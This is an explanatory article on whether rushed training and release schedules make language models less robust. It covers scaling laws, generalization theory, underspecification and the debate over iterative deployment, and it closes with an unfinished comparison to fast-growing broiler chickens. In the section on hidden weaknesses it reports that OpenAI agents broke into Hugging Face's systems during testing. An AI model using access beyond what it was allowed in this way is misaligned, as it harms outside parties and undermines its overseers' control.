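# Whether compressing training and release timelines makes AI models less robust

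## What a compressed schedule is and what counts as a fragile model

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take weeks or months of computation to train, followed by further training (called post-training) and testing. Companies competing to release the best model have a reason to hurry. A compressed schedule is a development plan with fewer training steps, less post-training or less testing than the same developer would otherwise have used. Developers and researchers disagree about whether such a schedule makes a model less robust, meaning less able to maintain its performance and conduct when conditions change.

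The words "the same developer" matter in that definition because the length of a project alone is a poor measure of haste. Two months may be ample for a small model but recklessly short for a large one.

### How developers make a model

A model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Each adjustment is called a training step.

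Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of it. In each round, Meta trained the model first on example answers and then on pairs of answers that people had ranked, so that it learned to favour the better one. Meta also added safety measures at this stage, so a developer who shortens post-training loses different things from one who shortens pretraining.

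Few developers publish their schedules. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives one for a 32-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. About 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the model's reasoning version, on a cluster of 1,024 chips. Pretraining and its follow-up stages took roughly 47 of those days. Post-training took about nine, including half a day of evaluating and merging candidate models and at least one day lost to crashes. The count leaves out most of the research, because the team had already worked out its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer.

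The same calendar includes two modest cases of shortened training. The team planned to pretrain on 5.93 trillion tokens but stopped at 5.5 trillion, about 7% early. It also released its first reasoning model after about five days of reinforcement learning (training by reward for correct results), then continued its best run for another 21 days and released the result as Olmo 3.1. The longer run scored better, so the first version could still have improved, but the higher score is not evidence that the earlier model was fragile.

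Before releasing a model, developers test it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. They or outside testers also try to provoke bad behaviour, for example with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. According to press reports, this stage has taken anywhere from days to months. Testing is one of several safeguards. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers combining safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards, so that the failure of any one does less damage.

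A developer can release a model in two ways. It can run the model on its own machines and keep the ability to patch or withdraw it. Or it can publish the weights, as Meta and the Allen Institute did, after which anyone can alter the model and nobody can withdraw it.

### Calendar time, steps, tokens and computing power

"Faster training" can mean reducing any of four quantities, and reducing one doesn't necessarily reduce the others. Calendar time is the number of days a run lasts. Steps are updates to the weights. Tokens are the amount of text the model has processed, which equals the number of steps multiplied by the tokens in each batch. Compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, that rule gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, the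 figure Meta reports.

The calendar time of a training run depends on how many chips share the work. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) cites the example of Meta's first LLaMA model. Each of 2,048 chips processed about 380 tokens a second, so together they processed 1.4 trillion tokens in about 21 days. With 4,096 chips, the same speed per chip and the same batch size, the run would take about ten and a half days. The model would still train on the same text for the same number of steps.

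In practice the gain is slightly smaller than that. When Meta went from 8,192 to 16,384 chips for the 405-billion-parameter model, it kept the batch at 16 million tokens, and the speed of each chip dropped from 430 to 400 trillion operations a second. At those speeds, with no interruptions, the whole run would take about 125 days on the smaller cluster and 67 on the larger one. So a developer that can afford more chips can finish 58 days sooner without compressing the schedule in the sense that matters for the model.

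A training run can also take longer without doing more training. *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?* (2026) compares ways of training on the same 108 billion tokens with the same hardware. One of them takes 10% longer than training with a constant large batch because its smaller batches leave the chips partly idle, though both use the same amount of text and arithmetic.

Step counts can also mislead. Meta doubled its batch from 8 million to 16 million tokens after the first 2.87 trillion tokens, so the run took about 1.15 million steps instead of the roughly 1.95 million it would have needed at 8 million. The model still processed every token. In its training notes, *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) cites earlier work finding that batch size has little effect until it reaches a critical value at which learning slows. Below that value, comparing step counts is meaningful only if the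 batch size is the same.

Epoch AI, an AI research group, estimates that training runs for frontier language models have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020. Pressure to release early has evidently not shortened pretraining runs overall.

### When a model counts as undertrained

By the standard measure, a model made in a hurry has not necessarily had too little training.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how a developer with a fixed amount of compute should divide it between a bigger model and more text. They trained over 400 models and fitted the final error, or loss, with a formula:

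L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that even an ideal predictor would make, since text is never fully predictable. The middle term is the penalty for a model that is too small, and the last term is the penalty for stopping after a finite amount of text. A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the runs. Compute grows with N times D, so for a fixed amount of compute, lowering one penalty raises the other, and the total is lowest somewhere in between. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. It outperformed a model four times its size that had used the same compute.

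A model is undertrained, in this sense, if it was trained on fewer tokens than would give the lowest error for its size and compute budget. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter has held up as a rule of thumb, though *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt at replication, disputed the confidence intervals around the published estimates. The best ratio also varies. Meta's fit, based on its own data and far more compute, gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or about 41 tokens per parameter.

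| Model | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per parameter | Multiple of the 20:1 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 0.05 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 0.09 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1 |
| Llama 3 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 1.9 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 172 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 94 |

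In the last row, fifteen trillion tokens divided by eight billion parameters is 1,875 tokens per parameter, over 90 times the ratio. Meta did this on purpose. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, the ratio is optimal only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget, and a developer who expects millions of people to use a model will spend extra on training to get a small one that is cheap to run. Epoch AI found in 2025 that recent open-weight models had about 20 times as much data per parameter as the ratio suggests.

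If Meta had cut the pretraining of Llama-3-8B by nine tenths to release it sooner, the model would still have had about 188 tokens per parameter, more than nine times the usual standard of about 20. This severely compressed schedule would probably have produced a worse model, but not an undertrained one by that standard. GPT-3 and Gopher are the reverse case. They were badly undertrained because the prevailing advice at the time was to favour larger models over more text.

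"Hurried" and "undertrained" are separate properties, and evidence about one isn't evidence about the other. More pretraining doesn't always improve a model. In a finding called catastrophic overtraining, a longer pretraining run leaves a model worse after later modification.

### Three kinds of robustness

A model can be robust to inputs altered without hostile intent, such as a blurred photograph or a misspelt question, or to deliberate attacks, such as jailbreaks.

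A model is robust to new surroundings if it still works well in conditions its developer did not try, such as with a different type of camera or a different population of patients. This is separate from robustness to tampering.

A model can also be more or less robust to changes in its weights, which a test of the unmodified model cannot measure. Users of a published model often fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller and more specific dataset, or quantize it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) measured this robustness by adding random noise of a fixed size to a model's weights and recording how much worse the model then predicted text.

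A model that is strong in one of these respects may not be strong in the others, so anyone who claims that haste makes models "fragile" needs to say which respect they mean.

### Hidden fragility and why it can exist

A hidden fragility is a weakness that does not show in the tests used to approve a model but appears under other conditions. Suppose a developer approves models based on their scores on test set A, and two models score the same. If one would do much worse than the other on test set B, but nobody ran that test, the weaker model has a hidden fragility.

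Real test results can show this pattern. Ettinger and colleagues set aside several benchmarks and did not run them on Olmo 3 until after its release, to check whether they had tuned the model to the tests used in development. On the mathematics tests that guided development, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored 61.9 and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored 62.0, so the two looked about equal. On a mathematics benchmark from the set-aside group, Olmo 3 scored 29.6 and Llama scored 40.3. This comparison only illustrates the pattern, because the models differ in size and training data, and the gap may reflect a difference in skill more than brittleness.

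The general explanation is called underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) applies the term to a training procedure that can return many different models with equally good scores on held-out data, which is data of the same kind as the training data but kept back for testing. The scores can be used to rule out worse models but not to choose among these, and which one the procedure returns may be an accident.

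In one experiment, researchers trained fifty ResNet-50 image classifiers on the same photographs by the same procedure. They varied only the random seed, a number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. On the ordinary test, the models performed practically identically, averaging 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test photographs, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. If the scores followed a bell curve, we would expect the best and worst of the fifty to be around ten points apart.

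*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021), a summary of the work, also notes that good results on one kind of damaged image poorly predicted results on another. It describes the same effect in models that detect eye disease from photographs of the retina. Performance on images from a type of camera not used in training varied more from seed to seed than the standard tests suggested.

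Those were mostly image models, and later work has looked for similar effects in language models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) assembled fifty pretraining runs of small language models, ten seeds at each of five sizes, and identified some runs as outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) tracked how much the predictions of models with different seeds differed during training. The predictions first became more similar, then diverged sharply, and then slowly converged again in all but the smaller models. This late convergence was faster in larger models.

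That last pattern suggests a way haste could matter, since a run that ends early might end while the seed still strongly affects the result. This is only tentative evidence, because agreement between models about the next word is not robustness, and models that agree can all share the same flaw.

### Creating a weakness and failing to find one

The fifty image classifiers had identical schedules and none was rushed, but some still did much worse than others on pixelated photographs. Hidden fragility can therefore occur without haste, so the complaint that hurried models are fragile combines two claims, that the models are fragile and that haste made them so.

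One possibility is that haste creates a flaw that the model would not have had with more training. To check this, a developer would train the same model on a short schedule and on a long one, then run the same wide range of tests on both. A single pair of models would not be enough, because the difference between them might be luck. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to work out how much the variation between seeds raises the evidence needed to call one medical imaging model better than another, and the same caution applies to comparing models trained on different schedules.

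The other claim is that haste leaves existing weaknesses undiscovered, even if it doesn't change the training. Researchers can test this claim by comparing what testers find in the same finished model over a short period and over a long one.

A public failure soon after a rushed launch fits both claims equally well, but the remedies differ. A developer who had tested the retina models on the new type of camera could have picked a seed that worked well on it, without any more training. If post-training stopped before a model had learned to refuse dangerous requests, extra weeks of testing might well reveal the problem, but the developer would still have to finish the training.

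## The three main views and where they part

People disagree about whether rushing creates weaknesses, hides them or does neither. Some think developers in a hurry cut robustness first because nobody can see it. Others doubt that the length of training has much to do with robustness. A third group, which includes OpenAI, thinks short release cycles make models more robust because users find faults that laboratories miss. These views concern different parts of a schedule, so a person can hold parts of more than one.

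### Haste leaves hidden weaknesses

On 3 October 2026 The Atlantic published "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", an essay by David Robinson, who had spent three and a half years at the company. He helped draft its preparedness framework (its policy on severe risks) and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). Robinson wrote that OpenAI is "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed" as it "sprints from one launch to the next".

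The argument for hidden weaknesses has five steps:

1. A developer has limited time, staff and computing power before a launch, so work on one thing leaves less for another.
2. Customers, investors and rivals can see launch dates, features and benchmark scores. They can't easily see how a model will behave in conditions nobody has tried.
3. A developer under competitive pressure therefore protects the visible things when it shortens a schedule.
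4. Making a model robust takes time, and so does checking that it is robust.
5. Robustness is therefore what the developer cuts, and the tests it uses to approve the model don't reveal the loss.

In resource allocation theory, animal scientists start from a premise like the first one. They assume that an animal has limited energy, so the more it uses for growth, the less it has for other functions.

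If the premises are right, shortening a schedule slightly can make a model much less robust. Suppose a team has twelve weeks before launch and plans to spend eight on new abilities and four on robustness work, which outsiders can't see. Then a rival announces an earlier launch date, and the team gives up three weeks, or 25% of its schedule. Shortening everything in proportion would leave three weeks for robustness, but keeping all eight weeks for new abilities would leave only one, a 75% cut.

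Economists have studied the same problem in pay. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when one part of a job is easy to measure and another is hard, strong rewards for the first can draw effort away from the second. Their result depends on the two kinds of effort competing; if doing one makes the other easier, rewarding the measurable part can improve both. A model that follows instructions more reliably might also be easier to make safe, so the premise of a limited budget doesn't settle the question by itself.

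Robinson's account fits the case where the two compete. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting that we seldom had the chance to consider big changes". He also called the industry's measures of how well AI systems match human values "coarse", which supports the premise that robustness is hard to see. Others who left OpenAI had made similar complaints. Jan Leike, who co-led a team there working on how to control far more capable AI, said in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Press reports said the team never received the computing power OpenAI had promised it.

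Company leaders have also shown some interest in slowing down together. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, called for the whole industry to slow down and that Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, backed the plan. A company that could slow down alone without any disadvantage would have little need for its rivals to join in.

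Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* points out that Robinson is neither a data scientist nor a programmer. His team wrote the documents that explain what a model does and what risks it might carry. He was therefore well placed to see how much time people had before a launch, but less so to judge whether another month of training would have changed a model. His complaints are mostly about planning, staffing and culture.

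His main example also only partly supports the argument. OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This happened during testing, so a later launch date alone would not have prevented it, though a better-isolated test environment might have. The episode is good evidence that OpenAI took too little care, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI trained the agents too quickly.

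Robinson wants something closer to the practice of nuclear power plants and busy airports, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". He wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. He also thinks stronger incentives have to come from outside the company. That follows if competition causes the cuts, since good intentions inside one company wouldn't be enough to stop them.

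OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". He also listed changes in progress: tighter security in research and testing, training models to complete tasks responsibly, more work with outside evaluators, and monitoring that catches worrying behaviour earlier in training. Constantin reports that OpenAI held back a model in the week of Robinson's essay, shelving a launch of Astra after it failed the company's own safety tests.

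That decision is evidence against the claim that developers always sacrifice safety to meet a launch date. It is weaker evidence against the argument about hidden weaknesses, because that argument concerns problems that tests don't detect, and OpenAI held the model back after a test detected one.

Altman has said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, challenged the idea of a trade-off more directly in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. According to 卜's Chinese summary of the interview, *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛”*, Brockman considers safety, alignment (getting a model to act as people intend) and capability equally important requirements that a developer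 has to advance together. According to the same summary, OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips, and much of its computing power went into safety and alignment.

Chips used for safety work can't train new abilities at the same time, so even on Brockman's account the two draw on the same supply. His case is stronger as a claim about growth, since a company whose chip supply is expanding quickly can devote more chips to both. But it can't add weeks before a rival's launch in the same way, and a compressed schedule leaves fewer of them. Brockman also said that safety and alignment are becoming bottlenecks in development. If so, developers have a commercial reason to work on them, and the premise that competition rewards only what is visible is too strong.

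### The length of training is not the source of robustness

Even a developer that did cut its training short might not have lost any robustness by it. The case for this comes mostly from research on how training works:

1. What a model learns depends on its data, on what the training rewards, and on settings such as the size of each weight update. The number of updates is one setting among many.
2. For some kinds of model, there is a proof that shorter training limits how much worse the model does on new data than on its training data.
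3. Models with identical schedules can differ widely in robustness, as the fifty image classifiers did on pixelated photographs.
4. Longer pretraining can even do harm, as in catastrophic overtraining.
5. A developer who trains for fewer steps therefore doesn't necessarily lose robustness, and one who trains for more doesn't necessarily gain it.

Moritz Hardt, Benjamin Recht and Yoram Singer published the proof in 2016 in *Train faster, generalize better*. They studied stochastic gradient descent, the basic method behind most neural network training. In the version they analysed, each step adjusts the weights to reduce the error on one randomly chosen training example.

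A model usually does better on the examples it trained on than on new ones, because it has partly adapted to accidents of the training set. The difference between its error on new data and its error on the training data is the generalization gap. Hardt, Recht and Singer proved that, averaged over the random choice of data and the random order of training,

gap ≤ (2L²/n) × (α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T)

Here n is the number of training examples and T is the number of steps. The step size α_t sets how far the weights move at step t for a given slope of the error. If the weights move by a distance d, the error on any one example changes by at most L times d.

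The bound holds under three conditions. The error must be convex in the weights, meaning its surface is shaped like a bowl, with no separate valleys to get stuck in. It must also be smooth, meaning its slope changes no faster than some rate β. And no step size may exceed 2/β, because a larger step could overshoot the bottom of the bowl and end up further from it than before.

The proof is based on how much any single example can matter. It compares two models trained on datasets that are identical except for one example. Both models start from the same weights, and their examples are picked in the same order.

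At most steps, both runs use an example that the two training sets share. Under the three conditions, such a step never moves the two models further apart. Once in every n steps, on average, both runs use the example that differs. That step can add at most 2Lα_t to the distance between the models, because each moves by at most Lα_t. Over all the steps, the expected distance between the two models' weights is therefore at most (2L/n) times the sum of the step sizes. Multiplying by L converts that distance into a difference in error, which gives the bound. If leaving out any one example would barely change a model, the model can't depend much on the accidents of its training set.

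Suppose there are 100,000 training examples, L = 1 and the step size is 0.01. After 100,000 steps the step sizes add up to 1,000, so the gap is at most (2/100,000) × 1,000 = 0.02. If the developer trains five times as long, the limit on the gap rises to 0.10. The table adds two other ways of running 500,000 steps.

| Training examples | Step size | Steps | Sum of step sizes | Largest possible gap |
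|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.02 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 500,000 | 5,000 | 0.10 |
| 100,000 | 0.002 | 500,000 | 1,000 | 0.02 |
| 500,000 | 0.01 | 500,000 | 5,000 | 0.02 |

A run five times as long has the same limit as the short one if its steps are a fifth of the size, or if the developer has five times as much data. So even in this theorem, how much total movement the training allows relative to the amount of data matters more than the number of steps.

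The bound is a good reason to doubt that longer training always helps, but it leaves out a great deal.

The bound limits the gap between training error and error on new data, not the error itself. A model that has hardly trained has almost no gap, because it is equally bad on old and new data. Suppose the short run in the example ends with a training error of 0.30 and the run five times as long ends with 0.10. The error on new data is then at most 0.32 after the short run and at most 0.20 after the long one, so the long run has the better guarantee even though its possible gap is larger.

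Large neural networks also fail the first condition, since their error surfaces are not bowl-shaped. Hardt, Recht and Singer proved a weaker result for such surfaces. If the step sizes shrink at least as fast as c/t, where c is a constant, the limit on the gap grows roughly with T raised to the power βc/(βc + 1). When βc equals 1, for example, the power is one half, so taking four times as many steps doubles the limit. Shorter training still gives a tighter limit, but few developers shrink their step sizes that fast.

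The gap also matters less in pretraining, because language models are trained on most of their text only once or a few times. A model's error on a passage it has not yet been trained on is a fair measure of its error on new text. The bound is more relevant to the later stages of training, where a developer may go over a small set of examples several times.

The theorem applies only to new data of the same kind as the training data, and this is its most important limit for the argument about haste. It does not cover jailbreaks, unfamiliar cameras or changes to the finished weights. Hardt, Recht and Singer were explaining why training works as well as it does, not claiming that hurried models are robust.

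A year later Elad Hoffer, Itay Hubara and Daniel Soudry published a paper with nearly the opposite title, *Train longer, generalize better*. They wanted to know why neural networks often do worse on new data when each training step uses a large batch of examples. They suspected that the networks were taking too few steps, while earlier researchers had suspected the large batches themselves.

One of their tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 50,000 for training. One pass through these photographs takes about 391 steps with batches of 128 and about 12 with batches of 4,096. After the same number of passes, a network trained with the small batches classified about 93% of new photographs correctly, compared with about 86% for one trained with the large batches. Adjusting the step size and some of the network's internal calculations recovered part of the difference. When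 the researchers also trained the large-batch network for as many steps as the small-batch one, it reached about 93% too.

One explanation for why shorter training could produce worse models is that a network's weights drift away from their starting point very slowly, with the distance growing like the logarithm of the number of steps. Weights that have travelled a certain distance after 1,000 steps would need about a million steps to travel twice as far. A run that stops early may therefore never reach the regions where good solutions lie.

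The two papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest. "Train faster, generalize better" proves an upper limit on the gap between training and test error, mainly for bowl-shaped problems, while "Train longer, generalize better" measures accuracy in networks that don't meet the theorem's main condition. Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry weaken the case that the number of steps is unimportant, because their large-batch network saw every photograph as often as the small-batch network and was still less accurate. But they also found a remedy specific to the shortage of steps, and they tested their networks on the same kind of photographs as those in the training set. Neither paper measured how well a model copes with changed conditions, so anyone who cites either one in the debate about fragile models has to assume that good performance on familiar data carries over to those conditions.

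### Short cycles make models sturdier

OpenAI's name for its own method is iterative deployment: it releases successive models early and corrects them from what use reveals. In *Our approach to AI safety*, a statement from April 2023, the company said it could not predict all the ways people would use or abuse its technology. For that reason, it wrote, "learning from real-world use is a critical component" of making systems safer over time. The argument can be put like this:

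1. People use a released model in far more ways than its testers can try.
2. Some faults therefore appear only in use.
3. A developer that releases early finds these faults while its models are still weak enough for the damage to be small.
4. Each model resembles the one before it, so what the developer learns from one helps it to fix the next.
5. A developer that releases often and in small steps therefore ends up with sturdier models than one that tests for a long time in private and releases in large steps.

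Arithmetic supports the first two premises. Suppose a fault appears at random in one out of a million conversations. Testers who hold 10,000 conversations have about a 1% chance of seeing it, and with ten times as many conversations the chance is still under 10%. In ten million public conversations, the fault will appear about ten times. Skilled testers do better because they look for faults deliberately. A fault that appears in public use also helps the developer only if someone notices and reports it. Even so, no practical amount of testing comes close to the variety of public use.

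A developer can test a model for six months and still learn from its use afterwards, so the fact that use reveals faults doesn't by itself justify shorter testing. OpenAI said in the same 2023 statement that it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer between the end of training and the public release. The case for releasing sooner also assumes that another month of private testing would teach the developer less than a month of public use, and that the public can tolerate the harm from the faults it finds.

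In March 2025 OpenAI described the method again in *How we think about safety and alignment*, this time explaining why it had become less cautious about individual releases. The company had once expected artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of work, to arrive in a sudden jump. A developer would then get little warning, and so should treat each model with more caution than its abilities seem to require. OpenAI cited its handling of GPT-2 in 2019 as an example of that caution. It now expected continuous progress, in which the way to make the next system safe is to "learn from the current system".

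Miles Brundage objected to this account within days. He had worked on the release of GPT-2 and later became OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence. He left in October 2024 after more than six years, writing that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for it.

Brundage first objected that OpenAI's release of GPT-2 had been iterative deployment. The company published the model in stages during 2019, from the smallest version in February to the largest in November, and shared what it learned along the way. Security experts thanked it for its caution. The example shows that a developer can learn from use and still go slowly, by giving a model to a few people first or by releasing a weaker version before a stronger one. The later statement doesn't distinguish between learning from use and releasing quickly.

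Brundage also objected to the burden of proof. He thought the document treated concerns as alarmist unless there was overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and that without such evidence the company would "just keep shipping". He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI. His criticism is about what a developer should do while it is still uncertain, which is compatible with learning from use. A developer that relies on finding faults after release will always be uncertain when it releases a model.

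Robinson's objection is more fundamental, because he thinks iterative deployment is flawed even when it works as OpenAI intends. He wrote that trial and error "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" and that their scale is growing as systems become more capable. Developers who use iterative deployment learn from these failures. OpenAI can accept that failures will happen and answer that small ones now prevent large ones later, which leaves the two sides disagreeing about whether the failures will stay small.

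The answer depends on how quickly failures become rarer and how quickly each one becomes more damaging. If each new model fails half as often as the last but each failure does three times as much damage, expected damage rises by half with every release, even though the developer is learning well. If each failure does only 50% more damage, expected damage falls by a quarter. Supporters of iterative deployment can point to years in which most chatbot faults were easy to fix. Robinson would reply that those years are a poor guide to agents that can break into another company's computers.

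### The points in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about five questions of fact. Not every view includes a firm answer to all five, which is one reason the views' supporters often fail to address each other's arguments.

The argument about hidden weaknesses depends most on whether capability and robustness compete for the same resources. They clearly compete for time, at least when the same people work on both. Whether they compete for computing power depends on how fast a company's supply is growing and who gets the new chips. It is harder to say whether they also compete inside the model, so that teaching it one thing weakens another. Comparing how companies divided time and computing power before and after a launch date moved would help show whether the two compete for company resources, but only experiments on models can show whether they compete within the weights.

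Researchers can test more directly whether additional training builds robustness. Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during training, and anyone with access to them can run the same tests on early and late copies. Those who think haste is harmful would expect the late copies to cope better with altered inputs and later changes. Those who doubt that training length matters much would expect no steady pattern, and in catastrophic overtraining the late copies cope worse. The comparison is imperfect because developers usually reduce the step size towards the end of a run, so an early checkpoint differs somewhat from the model that a shorter, properly finished run would have produced.

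Someone can doubt the value of more pretraining and still accept the value of more post-training. If post-training ends before a model has been trained on a certain kind of attack, the model might remain vulnerable to it. But the number of days is a crude measure of how much post-training helps. A week spent on new kinds of attack may add more than a month spent on examples the model already handles, and in that case hurrying does harm by reducing the variety of attacks in training.

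People also disagree about how many more faults testers would find in a longer test period. Robinson's call for time-consuming planning makes sense if testers keep finding serious problems for as long as they look. The case for early release is better if they find most of what they can in the first weeks. This may also be changing, since AI can now do some of the testing. According to 卜's summary, Brockman said OpenAI had used Astra to search the company's own systems for security flaws and help repair them. If tools like this let testers do a month of work in a week, developers could shorten the test period without testing less. The tools would help less with faults that take a long time to develop, or that appear only among people who behave differently from the testers.

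Finally, iterative deployment depends on whether a developer can repair a fault after release. A company that has published a model's weights can't do this, and even one that runs the model itself can't undo a break-in or return stolen data with a patch. Repairs can also be rushed, because fixing a fault in a model that millions of people are using usually means doing more post-training and testing quickly. If hurrying that work leaves hidden weaknesses in new models, it can leave them in repaired models too.

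## What breeding for fast growth did to farmed animals

The argument that hurried AI models hide weaknesses starts from the premise that resources are limited. Poultry breeders have unintentionally tested a similar limit for about seventy years by making the broiler, a chicken bred for meat, grow several times as fast as it once did. Researchers have measured the effects on the birds' legs, hearts and resistance to disease, and they found harm, but not everywhere they expected it.

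### How much faster broilers grow

In a 2014 paper, Martin Zuidhof and colleagues compared three strains of broiler raised side by side on the same modern feed. The University of Alberta had kept two of the strains without further selection since 1957 and 1978, and the third was a commercial strain from 2005. At 56 days, the 1957 birds weighed about 0.9 kg, the 1978 birds 1.8 kg and the 2005 birds 4.2 kg. Since the birds had the same food and housing, the difference was genetic.

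Farmers use most of the faster growth to slaughter birds younger. According to *Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry* (2026), a broiler needed 10 to 12 weeks to reach market weight in the 1950s and now needs five or six. *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which a commercial bird of the 2001 type reached 1.8 kg in 32 days, while a line preserved from 1957 took more than 100 days.

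Breeders also changed the bird's shape. Breast muscle makes up about 9% of body weight at five weeks in a line not selectively bred since the 1950s, but nearly 18% in a modern one. Because both growth rate and shape changed, it's hard to tell whether fast growth or the larger breast muscle makes a modern broiler lame.

### How researchers measure lameness

Researchers have studied lameness more than any other harm from fast growth. An assessor usually watches each bird walk and gives it a gait score from 0 to 5, on a scale developed at the University of Bristol. Dixon (2020), in *Slow and steady wins the race*, used a version from the RSPCA, a British animal welfare charity.

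| Gait score | What the assessor sees |
|---|---|
| 0 | A smooth, fluid walk |
| 1 | A slight unevenness that is hard to pin down |
| 2 | A definite abnormality, but the bird can still turn and run |
| 3 | An obvious defect such as a limp; the bird won't run and often squats |
| 4 | A severe defect; the bird walks only when driven or strongly motivated |
| 5 | The bird can't keep walking without using its wings or crawling |

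Researchers generally treat a score of 3 or more as a sign of pain, partly because lame birds choose feed containing a painkiller and walk better after taking one.

Surveys of commercial flocks have found a lot of lameness. In the largest British one, which Toby Knowles and colleagues published in 2008, assessors scored the gait of 51,000 birds at an average age of 40 days. About 27.6% scored 3 or higher, and 3.3% could hardly walk. Dixon also cites surveys that found 30% in Denmark and 57% across four European countries. But most of these figures are more than a decade old, and breeding companies have selected against leg disorders since then. Gait scores also depend on the assessor's judgement, so differences between surveys may be partly due to different assessors.

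### Fast and slow breeds side by side

A fairer test is to raise fast and slow breeds in the same place and have the same people score them. Dixon did this with 400 birds from each of four breeds. Three were the most widely used fast breeds from the three main breeding companies, and the fourth was a slower commercial breed. The fast birds reached 2.2 kg at about 35 days and the slow ones at about 48. In the fast breeds, 26% to 37% of birds had a gait score of 3 or more, compared with 10% in the slow breed.

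*A comparison of fast growing broiler chickens with a slower-growing breed type* (Baxter, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) reports on flocks from six working farms in Northern Ireland. Over 17 production cycles, each farm filled one house with Ross 308, a standard fast-growing breed, and a matching house with Redbro, a slower-growing one. Slaughter and mortality records covered about 762,000 birds. The Redbro flocks had fewer deaths, fewer culls and fewer carcasses downgraded at the abattoir, but the two breeds had similar numbers of culls for leg problems.

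The researchers assessed walking on only two of those farms, for one cycle each. At six weeks the average gait score was 1.16 for Ross 308 and 0.57 for Redbro. Even at seven weeks, Redbro birds walked slightly better than Ross birds had at six. The observer could tell the breeds apart by sight, which might have influenced the scores. Two of the researchers worked for Moy Park, the producer that was trying out the slower-growing breed.

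Only about 2% of the Ross birds in that study scored 3 or more at six weeks. In Dixon's study, at least 26% of the birds in each of the three fast-growing breeds did, and one of those breeds was Ross 308. Crowding can't explain the gap, because Dixon's birds had more room. The two teams used different scoring methods and handled the birds differently, which probably explains a good part of it. Both teams found that the slower-growing breed walked better, so that finding is more reliable than either estimate of how much better.

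The University of Guelph in Canada ran the most thorough comparison. *In pursuit of a better broiler* (Santos, Widowski and colleagues, 2022) describes 7,216 birds of 14 strains, raised in 164 pens over two years. The two conventional strains gained 66 to 69 g a day. The other twelve grew more slowly, and the slowest four gained 44 to 48 g a day.

The Guelph team set the birds two tasks instead of scoring their gait by eye. In one, they stood a bird in 4 cm of warm water, which chickens dislike sitting in, and timed how long it took to lie down, up to ten minutes. In the other, they laid a beam 10 cm high across the pen, with food on one side and water on the other, and counted how often each bird crossed it in five hours.

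At about six weeks old, the conventional birds crossed the beam 5.2 times on average and the slowest-growing birds 11.1 times. The conventional birds were much heavier by then, so the team also compared the strains at similar weights. The table gives the results of the standing test.

| Comparison | Conventional: weight | Conventional: time standing | Slowest strains: weight | Slowest strains: time standing |
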